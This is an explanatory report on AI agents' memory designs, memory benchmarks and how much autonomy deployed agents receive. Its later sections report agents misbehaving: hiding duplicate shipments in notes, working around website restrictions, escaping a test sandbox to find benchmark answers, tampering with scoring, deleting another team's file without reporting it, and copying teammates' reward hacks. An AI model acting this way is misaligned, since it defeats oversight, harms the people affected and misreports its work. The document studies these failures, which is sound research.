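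The airline could write a short program to check that all 40 passengers have seats on permitted flights. If the agent stopped after 25, the program would detect it and the agent could finish the rest. But the program couldn't determine whether the last seat on the evening flight should have gone to a passenger with a connection to catch.

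## Memory within and across sessions

System E changes the customer's booking on one day and checks her refund a week later, in a new session with an empty context window. Any information about the first session has to come from a stored record. A single long run has a milder version of the same problem, because once the window is full, older material has to be removed.

### Five kinds of memory

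| Kind | What it holds | When the model sees it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Every message, tool call and result so far | On every call | It fills up, and accuracy drops as it grows |
| Summary | A shorter version of older context | On every call after it replaces the original | It leaves out a detail that matters later |
| Scratchpad | Notes the model writes during a task | On every call, or only when the model asks | The model writes something false, or never rereads the note |
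| Searchable store | Many facts or documents | When a search returns them | The search returns irrelevant or outdated entries |
| Cross-session records | Files or database entries that outlast a session | When a later session loads or searches them | The facts have changed since the model wrote them |

The kinds overlap. A notes file is a scratchpad while the task is running and a cross-session record the next morning.

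Agents have trouble noticing when a summary has left out a detail. Halfway through the 40-passenger rebooking, a summary might read "20 passengers moved, 20 to go" and omit that passenger 31 must sit with her child. Nothing in the summary shows that anything is missing. If the scaffold keeps the full log in a file, the agent can still look the detail up, but it will only do so if it has some reason to.

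### An outdated fare rule

Suppose System E saves this note in May: "Economy, cheaper flight: refund the difference to the card." In June the airline starts paying these differences as travel credit, and System E saves the new rule in a second note. In July the customer moves to a flight that costs $40 less, and System E searches its notes for the refund rule.

Both notes match the search about equally well. If the May note comes up first, the agent promises her $40 on her card, and the payment goes through because the booking software doesn't check this rule. The agent then saves a third note, "Refunded $40 to card under the economy rule." The wrong rule now has the most recent date, so even a search that ranks newer notes first would return it.

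*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measures how often memory searches rank an outdated fact first. It uses 468 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for, and adds each version to the memory store in order. A standard similarity search put an outdated version first for 53% of questions. Sorting the two best matches by date cut this to 4.9%.

However, the old version was usually still among the results that another model had to read before answering. For one of the two models that Murshed tried, answers were less accurate when the results were sorted. In another comparison, two memory systems returned the same top result for every question but different numbers of outdated entries below it. When the entries showed no dates, the two systems' accuracy differed by 29.5 points with one reading model and 65.6 points with the other.

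Overwriting the old entry avoids the clutter, but the software has to detect that two statements are about the same fact. Matching full names put the current version first for 97.2% of questions. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", this fell to 16.9%. A looser method, which compared short forms with a list of full names, reached 71.4%. Fare rules could cause the same problem if a rule is recorded as "economy refund" in one note and "fare difference policy" in the next.

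New information can make an old fact out of date without mentioning it. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who cycles to work and later mentions a broken leg. They wrote 400 such scenarios and tested each in three ways: whether the model detects that the old belief is out of date, whether it rejects a question that assumes the belief, and whether it acts on the change without a reminder. The best model got 55.2% right overall. Systems often retrieved the update but failed to act on it. Newer models may do better than those tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

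The simplest remedy for the fare rule is not to store it. The airline already keeps the current rules, and the scaffold can load them at the start of every session. System E's notes would then hold only what no other system records, such as what the agent has promised the customer.

### A scratchpad tested on ten models

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested whether a scratchpad makes agents more reliable on long tasks. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in coding, web research and document processing. The tasks were split equally into four groups by how long they would take a person: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and over 2 hours. Each model attempted each task three times in a plain ReAct loop and three times in the same loop with a scratchpad, for a total of 23,392 completed runs. The scratchpad let the model save notes by calling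 a tool, and the scaffold put all the notes into the prompt on every later turn.

The study uses four measures:

- **Reliability decay curve:** pass^k for each group of tasks. The published curves actually show success on a single attempt.
- **Graceful degradation score:** partial credit from 0 to 1, equal to the total weight of the subtasks that the agent completed.
- **Variance amplification factor:** how much success rates vary between tasks over 30 minutes, divided by how much they vary between shorter ones.
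- **Meltdown onset point:** the first step at which the agent's choice of tools becomes disorderly, as measured by the entropy (the unpredictability) of its last five calls.

In the table, the middle columns show single-attempt success in the plain loop. The last two show partial credit on tasks over 30 minutes.

| Model | Success, up to 5 min | Success, over 2 hours | Partial credit, plain loop | Partial credit, scratchpad |
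|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 82.8% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 79.8% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 79.8% | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 66.7% | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.7% | 55.6% | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 54.5% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 51.5% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 34.3% | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.1% | 0.26 | 0.20 |
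| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 8.1% | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Average success fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest, but the decline varied widely by type of work. Partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in coding but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing, where a job that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need as few as four to eight tool calls.

The scratchpad didn't improve any model's score on the longer tasks, and the average fell from 0.60 to 0.55. Khanal and colleagues conclude that memory scaffolds "universally hurt", which is too strong, because they count six models as harmed and four as unaffected. They also classify a drop of 0.03 as neutral for DeepSeek V3 but as harm for GLM-4.5 Air and Llama 3.3 70B, and they give no margin of error for these differences. The losses for Kimi K2.5 and Mistral Small 3.2 look real, but the smallest ones could be due to chance.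 On shorter tasks, two of the Llama models gained slightly from the scratchpad.

Two of the four measures are also less informative than they seem. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate, so it is highest at 50%. MiniMax M2.5's success rate fell from 93.9% on shorter tasks to 83.2% on longer ones, which by itself would raise the variance by a factor of 2.4, close to the reported 2.60. For Qwen3 32B, the predicted and reported factors are both 1.26. The measure therefore adds little information beyond the success rates, and the paper's advice to prefer models with a high factor has little support.

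The meltdown measure flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs on the longest tasks, the highest rate of any model. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes end in meltdown. But the measure is based on the entropy of tool calls in a window of five, so an agent can cross the threshold only by using at least four different tools, which may be sensible. An agent that keeps repeating one call has an entropy of zero and is never flagged. The researchers had not yet checked the measure against runs that people had labelled as meltdowns.

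### Memory design or training

The scratchpad's design probably explains much of the result. The model still received the full history on every turn, so its notes mostly repeated what was already in the context window. Saving a note used one of a limited number of steps and lengthened every later prompt, and a run stopped if it exceeded a budget of 120,000 input tokens. About the only possible benefit of the notes was to draw attention to important facts. System E's notes are different because its second session has no other record of what the agent promised.

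Training may matter too. Khanal and colleagues gave off-the-shelf models a note-taking tool of their own design, and a model trained to use that tool might have learned when a note is worth writing. General ability doesn't explain which models lost the most, since Kimi K2.5 was about as capable as DeepSeek V3 in the plain loop but lost far more. To separate the two explanations, researchers could test models with and without training on notes, giving each model the full history in some runs and only recent messages in others.

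*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that memory design matters. It tests memory of an agent's own past work on websites with 451 questions, such as where to find a setting on a page or which step usually fails. The histories contain about 25 million or 115 million tokens, far too many for any context window. A memory system goes through the history and returns up to 200,000 tokens of evidence. The same model then answers from that evidence, whichever memory system is used.

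| Memory method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Simple search over saved page states | 40.1% |
| Best existing search method | 48.5% |
| Search over observations, events and strategy notes | 57.8% |
| Codex searching the history as files | 69.3% |
| Coding agent with added guides and scripts | 72.5% |

Because the answering model stayed the same, the 32-point range comes from how the system stored and found its evidence. But the two best methods use a coding agent, and developers already train coding agents to search through files, so that training may carry over to memory. These methods are also slow. Codex took about 182 seconds per question, nearly seven times as long as the search over observations, events and notes.

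### Why a bigger window isn't enough

An agent could avoid most of these design choices by keeping everything in its context window, but it may then answer less accurately than it would from short excerpts. In a preliminary test for LongMemEval-V2, GPT-5.4-mini answered 65.3% of questions correctly when given only the full past runs that contained the answer, and 86.3% when given short excerpts around the evidence plus notes on strategy. Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model, improved from 59.6% to 82.5%. Some of the full runs were too long for the window, so part of the gap comes from missing text rather than distraction. People had also marked the relevant passages in advance, which an agent can't count on.

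GPT-5.4-mini got 89.7% right when it could search the same full runs as files in Codex, with no one choosing the passages for it. Reading selectively worked much better than loading everything at once, though the comparison isn't perfectly controlled because the model also used more reasoning effort.

Questions about shortcuts and pitfalls remained difficult. On those about recurring problems with a website, GPT-5.4-mini scored 48.4% with the full runs and 46.7% with the excerpts and notes. Even with the right evidence in its context, the model often could not work out what an inexperienced colleague had done wrong.

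An early test with an agent that had to act gave a similar result. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), GPT-4o mini ran a simulated vending machine with the last 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of its history in its context window, and it did worse with more history. The model was small and each setting was run five times, so the exact ranking may not hold for current models.

### Remembering when nobody asks

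Most memory tests ask a question, and the question hints at what to look up. The original *LongMemEval* (2024) tested chat assistants on five abilities, including combining facts from several conversations and noticing when a fact has changed. *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports that every correct answer in *LongMemEval* is something a user or assistant literally said, and that published scores for memory systems on the test range from 68% to 85%.

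An agent gets no such hint. If the customer writes "same seat as last time, please", System E has to identify that it needs an old booking. *DolphinBench* (2026) calls this "know to remember". It proposes that tests should require agents to act rather than answer questions, and that each test should be solvable with perfect memory and impossible without it.

*Mem2ActBench* (2026) similarly requires the agent to fill in missing tool arguments from earlier conversations. *MemoryArena* (2026) also links tasks across sessions, so the agent must remember earlier tasks to complete later ones. For example, it might need to buy a product that is compatible with one it chose in a previous session. *Harness the Memory* (2026) rates four memory benchmarks on their coverage of operations such as updating facts, resolving contradictions and learning from failed attempts, and finds that each benchmark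 tests only some of them.

### A year of selling snacks

Vending-Bench tests memory as part of the work of running a vending machine business. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day for its machine, and has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. In the 2025 version, the agent saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history in most experiments, but it had a scratchpad, a key-value store (which looks up entries by name) and a searchable database.

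Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, but it finished its worst run with $476 and no sales. The one human tester reached $844. Agents often assumed that an order had arrived because the delivery date had come, then failed to stock the machine and got sidetracked. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and emailed the FBI about the $2 fee. It also wrote long daily summaries to the scratchpad and never read them back, although writing them may have helped it think.

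Backlund and Petersson argue that memory limits didn't cause these collapses, because there was almost no correlation between the day the context window filled up and the day sales stopped. For two models, sales stopped on average before the window was full, which supports their argument. The evidence is weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose sales stopped 51 days after its window filled. A full window loses old messages every day, so an important fact could have disappeared at any time during those 51 days.

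The best current models mostly avoid such collapses. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a year, with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and better tools for notes and reminders. A run produces 60 to 100 million output tokens. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent's context holds at most about 69,000 tokens at a time, so nearly all of its past is out of view. Top models still use their tools at a steady rate all year.

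GPT-6 Astra ended the year with the highest average balance, $15,515. GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428 and cost about an eighth as much per run. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.7 both finished between $10,500 and $11,200, while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reached only $9,235.

Models still have a lot of room to improve on Vending-Bench 2. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs reports that models "misremember prices all the time". Notes can also preserve bad behaviour. Grok 4.7, for example, wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. Such a note acts as an instruction in every later session, so an agent that can edit its own notes partly controls its future prompts. An airline might want to review these notes before the agent reuses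 them.

The final balance is a poor measure of memory, though, because an agent can check its inventory and emails again instead of remembering them, and profits depend heavily on bargaining. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The model recognised the test and recalled details from the paper. It also suspected that its suppliers and customers were fake, placed only small orders and bargained weakly. None of this suggests a bad memory. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark with several vending sites, makes the more general point that final results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

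The two studies that look most relevant don't show how much memory helps the newest models. Khanal and colleagues tested models with and without a scratchpad but left out proprietary ones. Vending-Bench 2 includes GPT-6 and Claude but gives them all the same memory tools. Running GPT-6 Astra for a simulated year with its notes disabled would be a simple way to measure this.

### Should an agent need memory?

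Some definitions require an agent to have memory, as does Weng's list of parts if it is read as a test of agency. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (2025) argues that memory lets an agent stay coherent over long interactions, find relevant knowledge and adapt to experience. System E, for example, couldn't keep a promise to the customer if every session began with no record of it.

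Two kinds of system count against requiring stored memory for agency. A plain loop without stored memory can do substantial work within one context window. In Khanal and colleagues' study, the three best models, working without a scratchpad, completed about 80% of the tasks that would take a person over two hours. A chatbot that stores preferences may remember for years that a user likes aisle seats, but it can't book a seat for her. A definition that requires only memory would include the chatbot and exclude the loop, which seems backwards. Requiring both memory and action would exclude the chatbot, but it would still exclude the loop.

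If the context window counts as memory, as it does for Willison, the memory condition excludes nothing that the loop requirement lets in, because every loop has a context window. If the definition instead requires storage outside the window, an empty notes file would satisfy it, and so would Claude 3.5 Sonnet's unread summaries. Requiring the agent to use its memory well would solve this, but then an agent that relied on an outdated fare rule might not count as an agent because of that mistake.

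It is also hard to say where an agent's memory ends. A coding agent that starts a new session can learn a lot about its earlier work from the code. System E could look up the $67 refund in the airline's payment history, even if it had lost its note. But it couldn't look up anything it had told the customer that no other system recorded, such as a promise to call her if the money hadn't arrived by Friday.

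## How much autonomy deployed systems are given

Whoever deploys an agent decides how much it can do without a person's approval. An airline could let System E handle refunds unattended for a week, or it could have an employee approve every message and booking change, using the same model, tools and notes either way. Benchmarks therefore can't show how much autonomy deployed systems have, so the evidence comes from interviews, surveys, published workflow designs and usage records.

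### Agents in production in 2025

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and ran a survey between April and November 2025. Fourteen of the teams had a system in production and six had a pilot. The survey drew 306 responses, and the main results use the 86 about systems in production or pilot use.

Sixteen of the 20 teams used structured workflows. One of these systems, which helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The model decides how to complete each stage but can't change the stages. Only one team let its agent explore without constraints. That agent maintains infrastructure and works in a sandbox (a closed environment), where automated tests check its changes before they reach real systems.

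In the survey, 68% of systems ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. Pan and colleagues treat this as further evidence of fixed workflows, but the number of steps doesn't show whether the model or a developer chose them. Some of the fixed pipelines had more than 20 subtasks, and a model-directed loop can stop after three tool calls. The 68% therefore measures autonomy rather than open-endedness, which is measured by the 16 out of 20 figure.

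The teams described several ways to limit the damage from errors. The last column is an inference about what each one leaves open.

| Measure | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | An agent investigates outages and writes bug reports, but can't change the live system | An engineer acts on a wrong report |
| Sandbox | An agent's changes must pass rule-based checks before release | The checks miss an error |
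| Restricted functions | An agent calls simplified functions that hide the production system | The agent misuses a permitted function |
| The user's own permissions | An agent can reach only what the employee using it can reach | That employee has very broad access |
| Human approval | Engineers carry out the agent's recommendations themselves | The engineer agrees without checking |
| Internal release | Employees use the agent, and customers don't | Employees rely on wrong answers |

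With read-only access, System D could find the cheaper flight, calculate the $67 refund and prepare the change for an employee to make. This arrangement would save the employee some work, but the customer might have to wait.

### What builders' own reports can show

Pan and colleagues found interviewees through their professional networks and then through further contacts. They advertised the survey at events for people who build agents, and company policies affected who could take part. They therefore advise against reading the percentages as estimates for all deployed agents.

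A bigger problem is that the sample contains only systems that reached at least a pilot. Among practitioners who had evaluated alternatives, 83% preferred agents to other software or to people doing the work, but a team that preferred an alternative would probably have had no deployed agent to report on.

The study is good evidence of what builders do and why. Teams said they accepted less capability in exchange for control, and 38% of survey respondents ranked technical performance, including reliability, as their top priority. The study doesn't show that the constraints made the systems reliable, because it reports no failure rates for tightly and loosely constrained systems, and 15 of the 20 teams had no benchmark of their own. Controlled comparisons of workflows and loops on the same tasks are better evidence on that point.

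Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) also found that people checked most of the AI's work. For *Agentic AI in Industry*, they interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about using AI to develop software. They assigned each company the level of its most advanced practice in production.

| Level | Practice | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Employees use AI tools on their own initiative | 0 |
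| 1 | The company provides AI assistants | 7 |
| 2 | Agents do specific, bounded tasks | 4 |
| 3 | Agents delegate subtasks to one another under human direction | 1 |
| 4 | Agents build complete software from a general description | 0 |
| 5 | Agents monitor, repair and rewrite software on their own | 0 |

Four of the companies had experiments that went beyond what they used in production. One, in a safety-regulated industry, had agents that rated the severity of possible malfunctions and drafted a table of requirements. It couldn't use them for real safety work, which requires documented limits on a tool's behaviour, because the same input might produce different outputs. Higher average accuracy would not have fixed this inconsistency.

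All the Level 2 companies required a person to verify the agents' work, and one required two evaluators for code review. At another, agents that reviewed code reportedly cut the time to fix bugs from days or weeks to hours. Like the production survey, this study recruited participants through professional networks, and it relies on a single person's account for some large companies.

### Workflows that nobody approves

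Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, collected 6,003 public workflows from n8n, a platform where users connect models, apps and databases by drawing a diagram. They examined the designs instead of asking the people who made them, tracing the paths in each workflow from a model's output to any step that could affect an outside service, such as sending an email.

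| Path from the model to an outside action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Includes an explicit human approval step | 167 | 2.78% |
| Includes only workflow logic, such as a branch or a format check | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Includes neither | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| No such path found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No traceable model step | 372 | 6.20% |

Of the 4,268 workflows in which a model's output could reach an outside action, only 3.9% had a detected approval step. The category for workflow logic also sounds safer than it is, because it includes branches that don't check anything, such as one that sends complaints to one inbox and praise to another. In one of the better designs, a model reads invoices, code repairs the format and looks for duplicates, and ambiguous cases go to a person. If the model misread $1,900 as $1,400, the result could still pass the format and duplicate checks.

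The 2.78% could overstate or understate human control. A workflow counts as having approval even if only one of its paths includes it. But some people check the result outside the workflow. One of Tang and colleagues' examples saves replies as Gmail drafts, which a person still has to send. Public workflows are also often tutorials or demonstrations, and the files don't show how many people run them or what they add before running them.

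The n8n designs show why "limited autonomy" is a misleading description of a fixed workflow. The model may have so little freedom that it only writes one message, yet that message can go straight to a customer with no human oversight.

| | A person approves actions | Nobody approves actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Code sets the steps** | An n8n workflow waits for a yes on Slack before publishing | An n8n workflow posts the model's text directly |
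| **The model sets the steps** | Claude Code asks before each action | Claude Code runs with its permission checks off |

Fixing the steps in advance makes some mistakes impossible, and review keeps some of the remaining ones from taking effect. A workflow that can only send refund emails can't cancel a booking, but it can promise the wrong amount to every customer. A developer writes the sequence once, whereas approval takes someone's time on every run. This may be why people who build small automations often include logic but leave out approval, although Tang and colleagues didn't ask them why.

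### Less approval in coding since 2025

Coding agents provide the clearest evidence that practice has changed since the production survey. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records from Claude Code and from the API that other companies use to access Claude. The median turn in Claude Code, measured from when Claude starts work until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then fell somewhat.

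Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that go wrong more often.

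Anthropic estimated that 73% of tool calls outside Claude Code had some human involvement and that 0.8% were irreversible. The 73% is an upper bound, because the model that classified the calls sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest ones (87%), presumably because approving hundreds of steps one by one is impractical.

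Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of its case is that turns lengthened smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users were slow to use what models could already do. But Anthropic sells the product, and a longer turn isn't necessarily a successful one. Its stronger evidence is that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

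In August 2026, Claude Code stopped asking users to approve each action by default on most plans. Instead, an automated classifier checks tool calls and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

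Anthropic's main argument for the change is that people weren't really reviewing the requests, since they approved 97% of them. To test whether people would notice a dangerous request, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers became less careful over a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

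The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer with a real database. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests don't make people behave safely, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results. He also points out that the classifier let 11% of the dangerous commands through. That is about an eighth of the testers' rate, so the classifier would lose its advantage if unattended agents attempted eight times as many dangerous commands.

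These results weaken any claim that a system is safe just because it has a "human in the loop". A system can require approval for every action and still receive almost no scrutiny. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, so people seem to be more careful with larger decisions. An airline employee might therefore do better to review one plan for rebooking 40 passengers than to approve each rebooking separately.

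OpenAI's researchers also hand a lot of work to agents. The heaviest users spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. But according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the agents completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without a person helping or taking over, and success ranged from 25% to 79% depending on the kind of work.

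### Unintended actions and cheating

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

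The security startup Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which agents cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary, as Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

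| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The averages can hide large differences between scenarios. A model with an average rate of 0.8% might cheat in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. The tracker also compares models, not scaffolds, so it doesn't show that greater freedom causes cheating. A fixed workflow without a delete function couldn't have removed the other team's file, but a model inside one could still fake a result.

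A model's cheating rate also depends on what it has seen. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". If several of the airline's agents shared a record of past cases, marking a bad shortcut as forbidden might not be enough, and deleting it from the record would be safer.

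Reports from users give some idea of what goes wrong in ordinary work. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. A classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.0% as reward hacking, and a report can have more than one label. It rated 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the incidents, and people rarely post about uneventful sessions, so the collection can't show how often agents misbehave.

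### Failures of reliability and failures to follow instructions

An agent that tries to follow its instructions and gets the date wrong has a different problem from one that ignores a restriction.

| Case | Kind of failure |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents don't complete 54% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided | Accuracy. Repeated runs would show whether it is also a reliability problem |
| A new model version breaks a working agent, as one team told Pan and colleagues | Reliability, because the agent doesn't withstand a change |
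| Claude works around a restriction on a real website | Following instructions |
| An agent tampers with the scoring of its own task | Following instructions |
| An agent deletes another team's file | Both, because it crosses a boundary and the damage is serious |

A model that cheated in every run would be consistent, so a test of consistency alone would miss the cheating. It would count as a safety violation under Rabanser and colleagues' reliability metrics, but only if someone had written down the rule it broke and checked for violations.

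Random errors and cheating also need different remedies. When errors are random, a programmer can run an agent five times and keep an attempt that passes the tests. Retrying can make cheating worse, because an attempt that games the tests also passes them. Preventing cheating takes hidden tests, restricted permissions or a reviewer who checks how the agent got its result. Gaps in the instructions can cause trouble too. If the airline's rules don't say whether an agent may upgrade a customer in order to change her flight, an agent that does so hasn't clearly disobeyed them.

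### The same error rate with and without review

An agent that fails more than half the time can still be a useful assistant. Suppose a researcher needs *T* hours for a task, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and checking its work takes *v* hours. If the attempt fails, the researcher does the task from scratch:

```
expected time with the agent = v + (1 − p) × T
the agent saves time if        v < p × T
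```

If an agent succeeds at a three-hour task 46% of the time, it saves time as long as checking its work takes less than 83 minutes. If checking takes 20 minutes, the researcher spends about two hours on average instead of three. At a 25% success rate, checking has to take less than 45 minutes. These figures assume that the researcher spots every failure. Two practitioners in Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues' study said that for some complex or niche tasks, writing the code themselves was quicker than evaluating and debugging an agent's version.

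Without a reviewer, the same 46% success rate would leave more than half the tasks undone or wrong, with nobody there to notice. Even a much lower error rate can be too high for an unattended system if errors are expensive. Let *e* be the error rate, *L* the cost of an error that takes effect, *v* the cost of a review, *c* the share of errors that the reviewer catches and *f* the cost of fixing a caught error:

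```
cost per request, unattended = e × L
cost per request, reviewed   = v + e × c × f + e × (1 − c) × L
```

Suppose System D makes a mistake on 2% of requests, an uncaught mistake costs the airline $300, a review costs $2 and a correction costs $10.

| Arrangement | Cost per request | Mistakes that take effect per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unattended | $6.00 | 20 |
| Reviewer who catches 90% of errors | $2.78 | 2 |
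| Reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors | $7.21 | 17 |

The 2% error rate is tolerable if the reviewer is careful, but if the reviewer is no more attentive than Anthropic's testers, the airline would pay for reviews and still bear most of the losses from the agent's mistakes. If an uncaught mistake cost only $20, leaving the agent unattended would cost an average of $0.40 per request, so a $2 review would cost more than it could save.

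These formulas use average costs, which can mislead when a few errors are catastrophic or when one misread rule affects every customer on the same day. An employee reviewing each refund would probably notice a repeated mistake by the tenth time, but an unattended system could make it a thousand times.

Review also becomes harder to sustain as agents produce more work. Some of the teams in Pan and colleagues' study have a second model score each answer, send the low-scoring ones to experts and have people check a random sample of the rest. The scores help only if wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones, but the random sample is useful either way. If the airline checked 50 unattended requests a day and 2% of such requests contained errors, it would find about one error a day. The check might come too late for the customer concerned, but the airline would quickly notice if a new model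 version raised the error rate to 10%.
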